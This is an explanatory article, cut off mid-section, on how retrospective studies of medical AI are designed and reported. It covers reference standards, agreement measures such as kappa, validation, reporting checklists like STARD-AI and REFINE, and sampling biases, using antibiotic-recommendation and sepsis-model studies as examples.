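# Retrospective Studies of Medical AI: Reporting Standards, Validity and the Choice of Reference Treatment

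## How a retrospective study of a medical AI is built

A retrospective study of a medical AI tests the system on old records. Researchers run it on data that a hospital recorded during ordinary care, before anyone had planned a study, and score the output against a reference. The system might look for tumours in scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying, or choose a drug. Nobody's treatment changes, because the patients left the hospital months or years earlier.

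*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) describes retrospective evaluation as the most common kind of evaluation and the first stage in a sequence. The next stages are studies in which clinicians read cases with the AI's help under controlled conditions, then silent deployment (running the AI on incoming patients in real time while hiding its output from clinicians), and finally studies in which clinicians act on the output in live care. Many systems do not get past the early stages. In *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026) searched four databases and found ten studies that met their criteria. In seven of the ten, clinicians had never used the system to treat anyone.

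Old records are practical to study because they already exist, often in large numbers. Corbin, Sung and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection*, used 8,342 infections from Stanford's emergency departments and 15,806 urinary tract infections from Boston. The computing is also quick and inexpensive. Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, had a large language model (LLM), software that generates text in reply to written instructions, suggest antibiotics for 493 past admissions to a Bucharest hospital. The run took about sixteen minutes. Reading the charts by hand was slower and limited the sample size. A bad suggestion also harms nobody. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic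 Selection and Dose Recommendation*, tested an LLM system on pneumonia records from two Beijing hospitals, the ethics committees waived patients' consent because the team used de-identified data and had no contact with patients.

### Which patients, at what moment, with what data

Suppose a company offers a hospital an AI that recommends the first antibiotic for adults who arrive with a suspected infection. Doctors usually have to choose this drug before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so the choice is partly a guess. To find out whether the advice is good, the hospital's researchers decide to run the system on records of last year's admissions.

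The researchers first select the patients, drawing 1,000 at random from the 3,000 adults whose admitting doctor suspected an infection. Selecting everyone whose discharge letter mentions an infection would be easy, but it would rely on information the admitting doctor didn't have and miss people who looked infected but turned out not to be.

If a doctor suspected an infection but gave no antibiotic, there is no prescription to compare with the AI's. Antonie and colleagues excluded such patients. They began with 14,879 admissions, narrowed these to 6,734 with a diagnosis that suggested infection, read 841 charts in random order, and excluded 262 because the patient had received no antibiotic within 24 hours. Smaller exclusions left 493 patients, all of whom had received an antibiotic, so the study could not show how often the LLM would have prescribed for patients whose doctors gave none.

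Next the researchers fix the moment at which the AI is supposed to act, often called time zero. In the example, it is the minute the doctor ordered the first dose. The system may receive only what was in the file by then: age, temperature, allergies, the first blood count, the admission note and cultures from earlier stays. An ordinary culture with susceptibility testing takes 48 to 72 hours, as Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues note, so the researchers must withhold the result that names the bacterium, even though it is in the same file. If they don't, the test has leakage, meaning that the AI has information it would not have in real use.

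Keeping strictly to time zero is hard. Antonie and colleagues set it at admission but gave the LLM data from the whole first 24 hours, including whether the patient had gone to intensive care or onto a ventilator. Staff may have recorded some of this after the first dose, and the team concedes that it could have favoured the LLM. The LLM also received a yearly summary of local bacteria and their drug resistance, so the information supplied for a patient in January could include bacteria that the laboratory didn't find until that autumn.

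Records can also lack information that a study needs. Zhang and colleagues had no reliable body weights, so they could not properly test doses that depend on weight. Doctors at the bedside also notice things that may never be recorded, such as how ill a patient looks and how fast they are getting worse.

### The reference standard and its older names

The researchers then need something to score the AI against, such as the antibiotic the doctor actually prescribed, a guideline, the opinion of a panel of specialists, or what happened to the patient. The choice can reverse the verdict. The Bucharest study scored the same recommendations in more than one way. Compared with the clinicians' prescriptions, the LLM's recommendations appeared poor. Of 493, only 57 (11.6%) were identical to the clinician's, and 345 (70.0%) had no drug in common with it. But the main measure was a set of rules about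 restraint, which a regimen broke if it included one of three kinds of broad-spectrum treatment with no recorded reason for it. By that measure, 17.0% of the clinicians' regimens failed, compared with 4.9% of the LLM's. Antonie and colleagues do not read this as proof of better care. They wrote the rules themselves, and an LLM that favours textbook defaults will tend to comply with rules drawn from textbooks.

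Engineers usually call what an AI's output is compared with "ground truth", and clinicians often call it the "gold standard". The widely used *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* dropped both terms and asks researchers to write "reference standard" instead (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), following a consensus survey completed by 72 clinicians, scientists, editors and statisticians. "Ground truth", they explain, comes from meteorology, where it means what an observer on the ground records as opposed to what an instrument senses from afar. "Gold standard" comes from currencies with a fixed value in metal. Both terms suggest a certainty that medical labels often lack. "Reference standard" means only what the researchers chose to compare against, and it is already the usual term in studies of diagnostic tests.

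Calling a reference diagnosis the "gold standard" or the "truth" can lead a study to count an AI's correct findings as errors. Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The gold standard for diagnosing it was long surgery, with laboratory confirmation of what the surgeon found. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The problem with the 'truth'*, describe how that consensus broke down. Surgeons cannot see through the outer wall of an ovary, and deep disease can hide under scar tissue. Imaging has meanwhile improved, and recent guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard. If a study treated the surgeon's report as the "truth", an AI that spotted a deep lesion the surgeon missed would be marked wrong.

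### Detecting, predicting and recommending

How hard it is to find a decent reference depends on what the AI does. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an event will happen later. Recommending a treatment is a different task from either.

The hospital in the example could have bought any of these. An AI for detection might flag patients with bacteria in their blood at admission, and the researchers could check its results against blood cultures, which are imperfect but test for the same thing. An AI for prediction might estimate the chance that a patient will need intensive care within a week, and the researchers could check its estimates against the patients' files for that week. The AI offered to the hospital recommends a drug, and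 the files don't record which drug was right.

When the AI recommends a different drug from the one the doctor gave, the record doesn't show how the patient would have fared on it. Suppose the doctor gave ceftriaxone, the AI recommends amoxicillin, and the patient recovered. Amoxicillin might have failed, or it might have worked as well while doing less to promote resistance. Competent doctors could often defend more than one plan for the same patient, so a mismatch may mean that the AI was wrong, that the doctor was wrong, or that both choices were reasonable.

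Antibiotics are one of the easier cases, since a laboratory can test whether a drug stops the patient's own bacterium from growing. Antonie and colleagues could check this for only 158 patients, a third of their sample. The LLM's choice was active against the bacterium in 110 of them (70%), and the clinicians' choice in 97 (61%). The other patients had no usable culture, and whether a patient has one depends on how ill they were and what their doctors did. A drug that is active against the bacterium can also still be too toxic or needlessly broad.

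### From matches to a measure

In the example, the researchers choose a panel of two infection specialists, who read each file up to time zero and agree on a treatment. The simplest measure is concordance, the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation matches the panel's. Concordance depends on how a match is defined. In Bucharest it was 11.6% for identical regimens, 27.8% for the same main drug and 30.0% for any drug in common.

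When regimens contain several drugs, researchers often give partial credit. If the panel chose ceftriaxone and azithromycin and the AI chose ceftriaxone and doxycycline, they share one of three different drugs, which gives a Jaccard score of 1/3. The F1 score combines the fraction of the AI's drugs that the panel also chose and the fraction of the panel's drugs that the AI also chose. It uses the harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if either fraction is low. Here both fractions are 1/2, so F1 is also 1/2. Zhang and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.81 for the choice of drugs at the hospital where they built their system, and 0.75 when dose, frequency and route also had to match.

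Other measures need a yes-or-no question about one part of the decision, such as whether a patient should receive a drug against MRSA, a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. In this example, the panel recommends the drug for 50 of the 1,000 patients. Sensitivity is the share of those 50 for whom the AI also recommends it. Specificity is the share of the other 950 for whom the AI does not recommend it. The table compares two imaginary systems that each recommend the drug for 50 patients.

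| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Panel yes, AI yes | 3 | 40 |
| Panel yes, AI no | 47 | 10 |
| Panel no, AI yes | 47 | 10 |
| Panel no, AI no | 903 | 940 |
| Raw agreement | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity | 6.0% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| Kappa | 0.01 | 0.79 |

System A agrees with the panel on more than 90% of patients and is useless. Almost all of the agreement comes from the many patients who plainly do not need the drug. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give. If System A had picked its 50 patients by lottery, it would match the panel on "yes" in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases and on "no" in 0.95 × 0.95, which adds up to 0.905. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

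(0.906 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.01

For System B, the same calculation gives a kappa of (0.980 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.79. A program that never recommended the drug would reach 95% raw agreement, higher than System A's, but its kappa would be zero.

This happens in published work. In *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, Klement and El Emam (2023) had two raters judge 27 papers on a list of quality criteria. Nearly every paper passed one criterion. Its mean score was 0.94 out of 1, which implies that the raters agreed on roughly nine papers in ten. Yet kappa was −0.054, meaning that agreement was slightly worse than expected by chance.

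When there are many drugs to choose from, chance matches are rare, so kappa is close to the raw agreement rate. The review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports two sets of 100 written cases in which LLMs agreed with specialists 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. A kappa therefore means little unless the reader knows what options were available. Agreement between human experts is a useful comparison. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Kappa stays the same if the AI and the panel are swapped, so it cannot show which of them was right.

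### What the researchers fix in advance

Before running the system, the hospital's researchers write down which patients they will include, when time zero falls, what counts as a match, the main measure, and the AI version and instructions they will use. The speed that makes these studies attractive also makes this step necessary. At sixteen minutes a run, a team could try twenty sets of instructions in a working day and publish only the best result. Tejani and colleagues ask researchers to state their hypothesis beforehand to limit such data dredging. The Bucharest team named one primary measure in advance, fixed the random order of the charts before extracting detailed data, and recorded the exact model (GPT-5.2).

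The chosen measure can still be a poor one. The same team's penalty score counted an unjustified carbapenem, a class of antibiotic that hospitals try to reserve, as twice as bad as the other two violations, a weighting the team calls pragmatic.

The list should also include the number of patients. System B's sensitivity of 80% was calculated from only 50 of the thousand patients, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Van Calster and colleagues repeat a common rule of thumb that a test of a model on new patients should include at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer category.

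### Internal, temporal and external validation

The score also depends on how closely the test patients resemble the ones whose data developers used to build the system. Testing a model on the data used to build it gives its apparent performance, which tends to overstate how well it will do on new patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrate this with records from a trauma trial. They fitted models that predicted death from four clinical variables and ten variables of random noise, and measured each model's c-statistic. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In small samples the apparent c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model built on all the data scored 0.815.

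Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population used to develop it, for instance by holding some back from training. If the hospital in the example had built its own AI, it might have trained it on 700 of the 1,000 patients and tested it on the other 300. Collins and colleagues object to calling such a randomly selected test group independent, because it comes from the same dataset and a team can redraw the split until the result looks good. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same place, such as this year's admissions for a system built on last year's. External validation usually means testing in another hospital or country, though Van Calster and colleagues also count temporal validation as external, and *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* rates it a weak form of external validation. Since the company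 built its AI elsewhere, the hospital's test is external, as long as nobody adjusts the system's instructions using the same 1,000 files first.

The word "validation" is ambiguous because engineers also use it for the stage at which they tune a model. Tejani and colleagues prefer "internal testing" and "external testing". Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time. They cite a study of 104 heart disease models in which the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and so harder to tell apart.

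Scores can also rise at a second hospital. Zhang and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.86 there and 0.81 at the first. With 98 and 70 patients, the difference could easily be chance, but the team suggests that the system did better because prescribing was simpler at the second hospital. Quinolones, a single class of drug, made up 72% of the antibiotic entries there and 53% in the first hospital's test set.

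## What the reporting standards require and what they leave out

Two kinds of document help researchers write up or judge a study like the hospital's. A reporting guideline lists what a paper must disclose, usually as a checklist that authors complete and submit with their manuscript. An appraisal tool is a set of questions that helps readers decide how far to trust a finished paper's results. Suppose the two specialists on the hospital's panel saw the AI's recommendation before they chose their own. Disclosing this in the paper satisfies the reporting guideline, but a reader using an appraisal tool should still mark the paper down because the AI may have swayed the panel.

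Even people who study reporting guidelines sometimes confuse them with appraisal tools. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 reporting guidelines for health AI from 2020 to 2025, but one of them, PROBAST+AI, is an appraisal tool.

### STARD-AI

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) covers studies that compare a test with a reference standard and report figures such as sensitivity and specificity. It first appeared in 2003 and was revised in 2015. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI, based on a consensus process with more than 240 participants.

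The new checklist has 40 items, some with lettered parts, for a total of 48 lines. Fourteen lines are new, four are modified and thirty are unchanged from 2015. *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol of a study that tests software for detecting AI-written text, paraphrases every line and marks which are new. Most of the new lines concern the data and how the AI was developed. The table shows seven of the new lines, with what the hospital's researchers might write for each.

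| Line | What authors must report | A possible answer for the antibiotic study |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The source of the data, and whether it comes from routine care, the study itself or an open repository | Files from last year's admissions, recorded during routine care |
| 12 | Who labelled the data, with what expertise and procedure | Two infection specialists, who read each file up to time zero and agreed on a treatment |
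| 15b | How developers trained and tested the AI, with the size of each dataset | Whatever the company is willing to disclose |
| 23 | An analysis of errors, bias and fairness | Concordance by age, sex and ethnic group, with a review of the worst mismatches |
| 28 | Whether the condition is as common in the data as among the intended patients | Yes, because the 1,000 patients are a random sample of adults with suspected infection |
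| 29 | How an external dataset differs from the developers' own | Older patients and more drug resistance than in the company's data |
| 40b | Whether the AI's outputs are stored and open to audit | All 1,000 recommendations saved, with the date and model version |

The modified line on eligibility now applies to both patients and data. The hospital would report its rule for choosing patients and, separately, how many files it dropped because the admission note was missing. Another modified line calls for the characteristics of the patients in each dataset, including the training datasets.

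A completed line can still contain little information. For line 15b, *AUDIT-AI* states that the software it tests is proprietary and that the vendors do not disclose how they developed it. The hospital would probably have to write something similar about a commercial product.

Three lines deal with the choice and definition of the reference standard, and STARD-AI keeps all of them from 2015. The wording below is that of Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, with the new line numbers:

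- 16a: "Reference standard, in sufficient detail to allow replication".
- 16b: "Rationale for choosing the reference standard (if alternatives exist)".
- 16c: "Definition of and rationale for test positivity cut-offs or result categories", applied to the reference. Authors must also separate the cut-offs they fixed in advance from those they explored afterwards.

For 16a, the hospital's researchers would describe the specialists' training, what they read and how they settled disagreements. For 16b, they would explain why they chose a panel over a guideline or the doctor's own prescription. For 16c, they would list the panel's categories of answer, such as whether or not a patient needs a drug against MRSA. If the reference were a laboratory culture instead, they would give the drug concentration above which the laboratory calls a bacterium resistant.

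Two nearby lines also affect how readers should interpret the score. Line 17b covers whether the people who set the reference knew the AI's results. Line 19 covers indeterminate cases, which in the example are the patients on whom the specialists could not agree. Leaving out 100 such patients would probably raise concordance, because the remaining cases would be easier.

### Predictions, images and language models

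TRIPOD+AI is the usual guideline for models that estimate a probability. Its 27-item checklist replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which Collins and colleagues say researchers should no longer use. CLAIM, the medical imaging checklist, has had 44 items since Tejani and colleagues updated it in 2024.

LLMs create reporting problems that these lists barely cover. The same instructions can produce different answers, because an LLM picks each word or word fragment at random from weighted options. A setting called temperature controls how much these picks vary. The answer also depends on the wording of the prompt, which is the instructions and patient data that researchers give the model. A product name doesn't identify a model precisely, because a vendor can sell several versions under similar names.

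TRIPOD-LLM, which appeared online in July 2024, extends TRIPOD+AI to large language models (LLMs). It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and which ones apply depends on the kind of study. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines for health research, says the guideline covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM.

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) goes into more technical detail. Its 44 items also cover foundation models, large general models that others adapt to particular tasks. Authors must give the model's exact version or identifier, its release date and the date its training data ends. They must print the full prompt and describe how they arrived at it, including earlier versions. They must also report the temperature, the number of attempts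 and how they chose among several outputs.

That last requirement can matter a great deal. For example, an LLM might have a 50% chance of matching the panel each time it reads a given file, and the researchers might run every file three times. If they count only the first answer, concordance will be about 50%. If they count a match whenever any of the three answers agrees with the panel, and the runs are independent, concordance will be about 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). A reader who doesn't know which rule the researchers used cannot interpret either number.

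REFINE also covers contamination, which occurs when an LLM's training data included the test cases. Authors must state when a dataset became public, because anything published before the model's training cutoff may have been in its training data. Private hospital files carry less of this risk.

REFINE has one item on the reference standard. Authors must report what type they used (for example, a pathology result, a radiology report, follow-up or an expert panel), who the annotators were, how many there were and how they resolved disagreements. The checklist is new, and Mese and colleagues did not test it with outside users before releasing it. About two thirds of its developers specialise in AI for radiology.

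### Judging a study with PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2019 tool for appraising prediction models, a term it uses to include detection models. As in TRIPOD+AI, the plus sign means the tool covers conventional statistics as well as machine learning. An assessor answers questions in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the information the model receives), outcome, and analysis. Answers range from "yes" and "probably yes" to "no", with a separate option for missing information. The assessor then rates each domain, treating a single "no" as a warning that doesn't settle the rating.

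Sixteen of the questions concern how developers built the model and eighteen concern how researchers tested it, with a separate verdict for each part. Moons and colleagues reason that developers make a model once, like a drug or a device, while others may test it many times. They define bias as a systematic gap between the performance a study reports and the model's true performance. Building a model does not itself involve reporting its performance, so the first part rates quality instead. Depending on how good the test is, a study can accurately measure the performance of a badly built model or misjudge a good one. The hospital in the example only tested a system that a company had built, so someone assessing its study would need only the second part.

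In PROBAST+AI the "outcome" is whatever the model is supposed to detect or predict, so the questions about it are the ones that bear on the reference standard. There are four, and they are the same in both parts:

- whether the researchers defined and assessed the outcome appropriately;
- whether they did so in a similar way for all participants;
- whether those who assessed the outcome did so without using or knowing the predictor data;
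- whether the interval between recording the predictors and assessing the outcome was appropriate.

The first of these questions goes further than anything in a reporting checklist, because the answer can be "no" even when a paper describes its reference perfectly. But the answer depends heavily on how the assessor interprets "appropriately". If the reference is the treating doctor's prescription, an assessor will answer "yes" only if they think that is a fair reference.

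The tool also covers two kinds of leakage. One question is whether the predictors would have been available when the model was meant to be used, which is the problem of time zero. Another is about what the tool calls "data leakage", where data from the model's development gets into the test. A paper can therefore correctly state that it avoided data leakage in this sense, even if the AI was given a culture result from two days after time zero.

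The established tools for appraising diagnostic studies belong to the QUADAS family (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). A version for AI, QUADAS-AI, doesn't seem to be finished yet. Its developers published a protocol, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, in 2024. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* (May 2025) called QUADAS-AI a draft and used the older QUADAS-2. *Detection and Management of Geographic Atrophy Secondary to Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (November 2025) found no complete set of items and compiled its own, with four domains and nine questions. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* (January 2026) describes QUADAS-AI as having five domains.

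Two reviews that both report using QUADAS-AI may therefore have used different questions, so their ratings may not be directly comparable. QUADAS-AI also builds on QUADAS-2, but a newer version of the general tool, *QUADAS-3*, came out in February 2026.

Reviewers are already using the unfinished tool. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a September 2026 review of AI for an autoimmune disease, used it to rate 22 of 29 studies at high or unclear risk of bias overall. The main problem was how the studies had selected patients. On the reference standard, the review rated 24 of the 29 at low risk, and the main reason for a high-risk rating was that the people assessing the reference were not blinded.

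### Which standard fits which task

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging researchers, assigns STARD-AI to studies of diagnostic accuracy and TRIPOD+AI to studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. It is less clear which guideline fits studies of AI systems that recommend treatment.

| Standard | Type | Detection | Prediction | Treatment recommendation |
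|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Reporting | Yes | Partly | Yes-or-no parts of the decision |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting | Yes | Yes | Any probability behind the recommendation |
| CLAIM 2024 | Reporting | Images only | Images only | Little, unless the system reads images |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting | LLMs only | LLMs only | LLMs only, on a broad reading of its scope |
| REFINE | Reporting | LLMs and foundation models | LLMs and foundation models | The model and prompts, but not what counts as a match |
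| PROBAST+AI | Appraisal | Yes | Yes | Poor fit |
| QUADAS-AI | Appraisal | Unfinished | No | No |

The hospital's researchers would have trouble filling in STARD-AI for their antibiotic study because its items refer to a "target condition", the disease that a test is supposed to find. Bossuyt and colleagues define a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether that condition is present. The choice between ceftriaxone and amoxicillin has no target condition, so the items on how severe the condition was, and on what other diagnoses the patients without it had, would have no obvious answer.

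The researchers could still complete the form, as the *AUDIT-AI* team did for a study without patients by marking the clinical lines "not applicable". The researchers could also apply STARD-AI properly to one part of the decision, such as whether a patient needs a drug against MRSA. Bossuyt and colleagues suggest using STARD beyond diagnosis, including for tests that help select a treatment. But splitting a prescription into yes-or-no questions doesn't assess whether the whole plan was reasonable, which is what clinicians care about.

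PROBAST+AI fits worse. One of its questions is whether assessors judged the outcome without using the predictor data. The hospital's specialists need the patient's age, allergies and blood count to choose an antibiotic, and the AI receives the same facts. Read literally, the question would count against every study that uses an expert panel as the reference for treatment. Another question is whether researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example by checking calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often events occur. An AI that only names a drug gives no probability to check.

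The LLM guidelines are a closer fit. TRIPOD-LLM's scope, as the EQUATOR Network describes it, includes an antibiotic study that uses an LLM, but Mese and colleagues describe the guideline more narrowly, as one for diagnostic and prognostic prediction. REFINE covers medical research with LLMs in general and would require the hospital to report the model, the prompts and the make-up of the panel.

Its item on the reference standard, however, is worded as if annotators who disagree will end up with one answer. Suppose one specialist prefers ceftriaxone, the other prefers amoxicillin, and they settle on ceftriaxone. An AI that recommends amoxicillin then counts as wrong, although half the panel initially preferred the same drug. Neither REFINE nor STARD-AI has an item for how many plans the specialists would have accepted, and neither specifically requires authors to say whether a match means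 the same drug, or also the same dose and route. A conscientious team could report both under "result categories" or "performance metrics", but a team that left them out could still complete those items.

A guideline for this kind of study may exist, but it is hard to find. None of the 27 documents that Vinay and colleagues collected is specifically about treatment recommendations, though their search covered only open-access articles in English up to December 2025. The closest guidelines are for other kinds of study. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, DECIDE-AI covers the first use of an AI in live care, and the TARGET statement covers observational studies designed to imitate a randomised trial. For now, the hospital would do best to combine REFINE with the STARD-AI items on patients and reference standard, and then define for itself what counts as a match.

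### How well studies comply

Journals have promoted STARD for more than twenty years, but the early gains in reporting were small. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which papers reported an average of 1.4 more items after the 2003 version appeared than before.

Reporting in LLM studies is often poor. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology papers published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Every paper named its model, but far fewer gave the details that another team would need to repeat the work:

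| What the paper reported | Share of 246 papers |
|---|---|
| Whether the study was retrospective or prospective | 41.5% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access to the model | 35.8% |
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared. The share of papers that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and no other element changed by more than chance could explain. This is a weak test of the guideline because the later group ends only five months after its publication, and many of those authors had probably finished their studies before it appeared.

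Smaller reviews found similar gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for LLMs. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney care and found that authors often left out how they had prompted the model and seldom shared their code.

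Compliance scores can make studies look better than they are. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a July 2026 review of AI for detecting disease around dental implants, the average paper met 73.3% of the CLAIM items, but none tested its system on outside data, registered the study or made a protocol available. Such percentages give every item equal weight. A paper scored this way on STARD-AI could skip all three lines on the choice and definition of the reference standard and still complete 45 of the 48 lines, or 94%.

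### Complete reports and poor references

Better compliance would not improve the references. Suppose the hospital's researchers run short of money, drop the panel and score the AI against whatever the admitting doctor prescribed. They can still complete all three lines. For 16a, they write that the reference is the first antibiotic on the drug chart; for 16b, that every patient in the study has one and that it costs nothing to collect; and for 16c, that a match means the same main drug, as they decided in advance. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a similar guideline for research on root canal treatment, explicitly allows practical availability, the kind of reason given under 16b, as grounds for choosing a reference.

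Describing the drug chart in more detail would not make the doctors' first guesses a better reference. In the Bucharest study, an AI that copied the clinicians every time would have scored 100% concordance while recommending an inactive drug for 61 of the 158 patients whose bacterium the team could check.

A paper can also do badly on the checklist even though its result is sound. A team might assemble an excellent panel, have it work without seeing the AI's output, and then describe all this in one vague sentence. Careful teams probably tend to both establish the reference well and report it well, but a completed checklist is weak evidence that a reference is valid.

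Other parts of a study can also be openly reported and still be unsound. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it follows the core principles of STARD-AI and reports using 25 patients with each of two cancers. With groups that small, one misclassified patient changes sensitivity or specificity by four percentage points. Equal groups also don't reflect ordinary practice, where one of the two cancers is much more common.

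Supporters of reporting guidelines can answer that the guidelines were not designed to certify a reference. Bossuyt and colleagues say that the original STARD group chose items that would help readers judge the potential for bias and whether the findings apply to their own patients. On this view, it is enough for the hospital's paper to report that the reference was the doctor's prescription, because any infection specialist will see the weakness. Disclosure also makes outside scrutiny possible. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, needed the methods sections to establish that 34 of 44 dental AI studies had no independent reference or gave too little detail to tell.

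This is a good defence of the guidelines, but it assumes that readers get the information and know what to do with it. A hospital manager who sees "94% agreement" in an abstract may never reach the methods section. The rationale for the reference would help readers most, but auditors find it hard to check. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, an audit of compliance with STARD, the reviewers dropped it from their scoring because they couldn't tell whether a paper without a rationale had forgotten to include one or had no alternative reference to choose from. That doubt hardly arises in studies of treatment recommendations, where researchers nearly always have several references to choose from, so an auditor could fairly count any missing rationale as an omission.

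Readers who distrust a study's reference could check whether the result depends on it if they had the AI's answers for each patient. With the hospital's 1,000 stored recommendations and access to the files, another team could score the same output against a guideline or a second panel. Line 40b of STARD-AI comes close to requiring authors to share these outputs, but they only have to say whether the outputs are stored and available, so a paper that says they are not still complies.

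## How records of past care distort the results

Scoring an AI's stored outputs against a better reference helps only if the underlying records are sound. Hospital staff write records to treat patients and to bill for the treatment, so a file's contents depend on what the doctors suspected, ordered and did. Researchers who read the file as a neutral description of the patient will misjudge the AI. The error usually favours the AI, but some of the biases below make a system look worse than it is.

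### Who gets into the sample

Suppose the hospital's researchers kept only files with a recorded weight, a full set of blood results and a bacterial culture. They would have no missing data, but they would exclude patients whom the emergency department sent home within hours, and those who died or moved to another hospital before their tests were complete. The remaining patients would be those whom doctors had investigated thoroughly. The AI would receive more information about them than about a typical new patient, so its score would probably be too high.

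Such exclusions affect the evidence on the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used prediction systems in American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model, made by the records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. On the developer's advice, they ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores had proved erratic. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

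The team then set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. At the University of Michigan, which had the highest exclusion rate, that is about 42% of the cases before exclusions (0.60 × 0.699). Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients on arrival, so an alert might have added little. But a manager who reads "60% sensitivity" would not guess that the calculation leaves out three cases in ten. A study can correct this by including everyone for whom the hospital would use the AI, counting a missing output as no alert, and also reporting the sensitivity after exclusions.

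Developers can also make an AI look more accurate by testing it on people who are easy to tell apart. For example, an AI that detects bacteria in the blood might be tested on 100 intensive care patients who have them and 100 healthy volunteers. Fever and a high white cell count would separate the two groups almost perfectly. In an emergency department, the AI must also rule out infection in patients whose fever comes from an inflamed pancreas and catch infections that are still mild, so its specificity and sensitivity would both be lower. Epidemiologists call this dependence on the range of patients tested a spectrum effect.

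Age alone can produce a large spectrum effect. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently in three Boston-area hospitals. Among patients who stayed free of sepsis, it raised false alarms for 0.8% of those under 34 and 32.2% of those over 69. The c-statistic was 0.87 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older one. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Epic's model also did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

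A random sample of all adults with suspected infection, like the one in the antibiotic example, avoids most of this problem. PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues, includes a question about whether the inclusions and exclusions left a representative dataset. Even with a representative dataset, the AI can work badly for one group while its overall results look good, so the researchers should report results by age and ward.

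### When only some patients get the definitive test

Definitive tests are often invasive or expensive, so doctors reserve them for patients they suspect have the disease. If researchers then score the AI only on patients who had the test, the results have verification bias.

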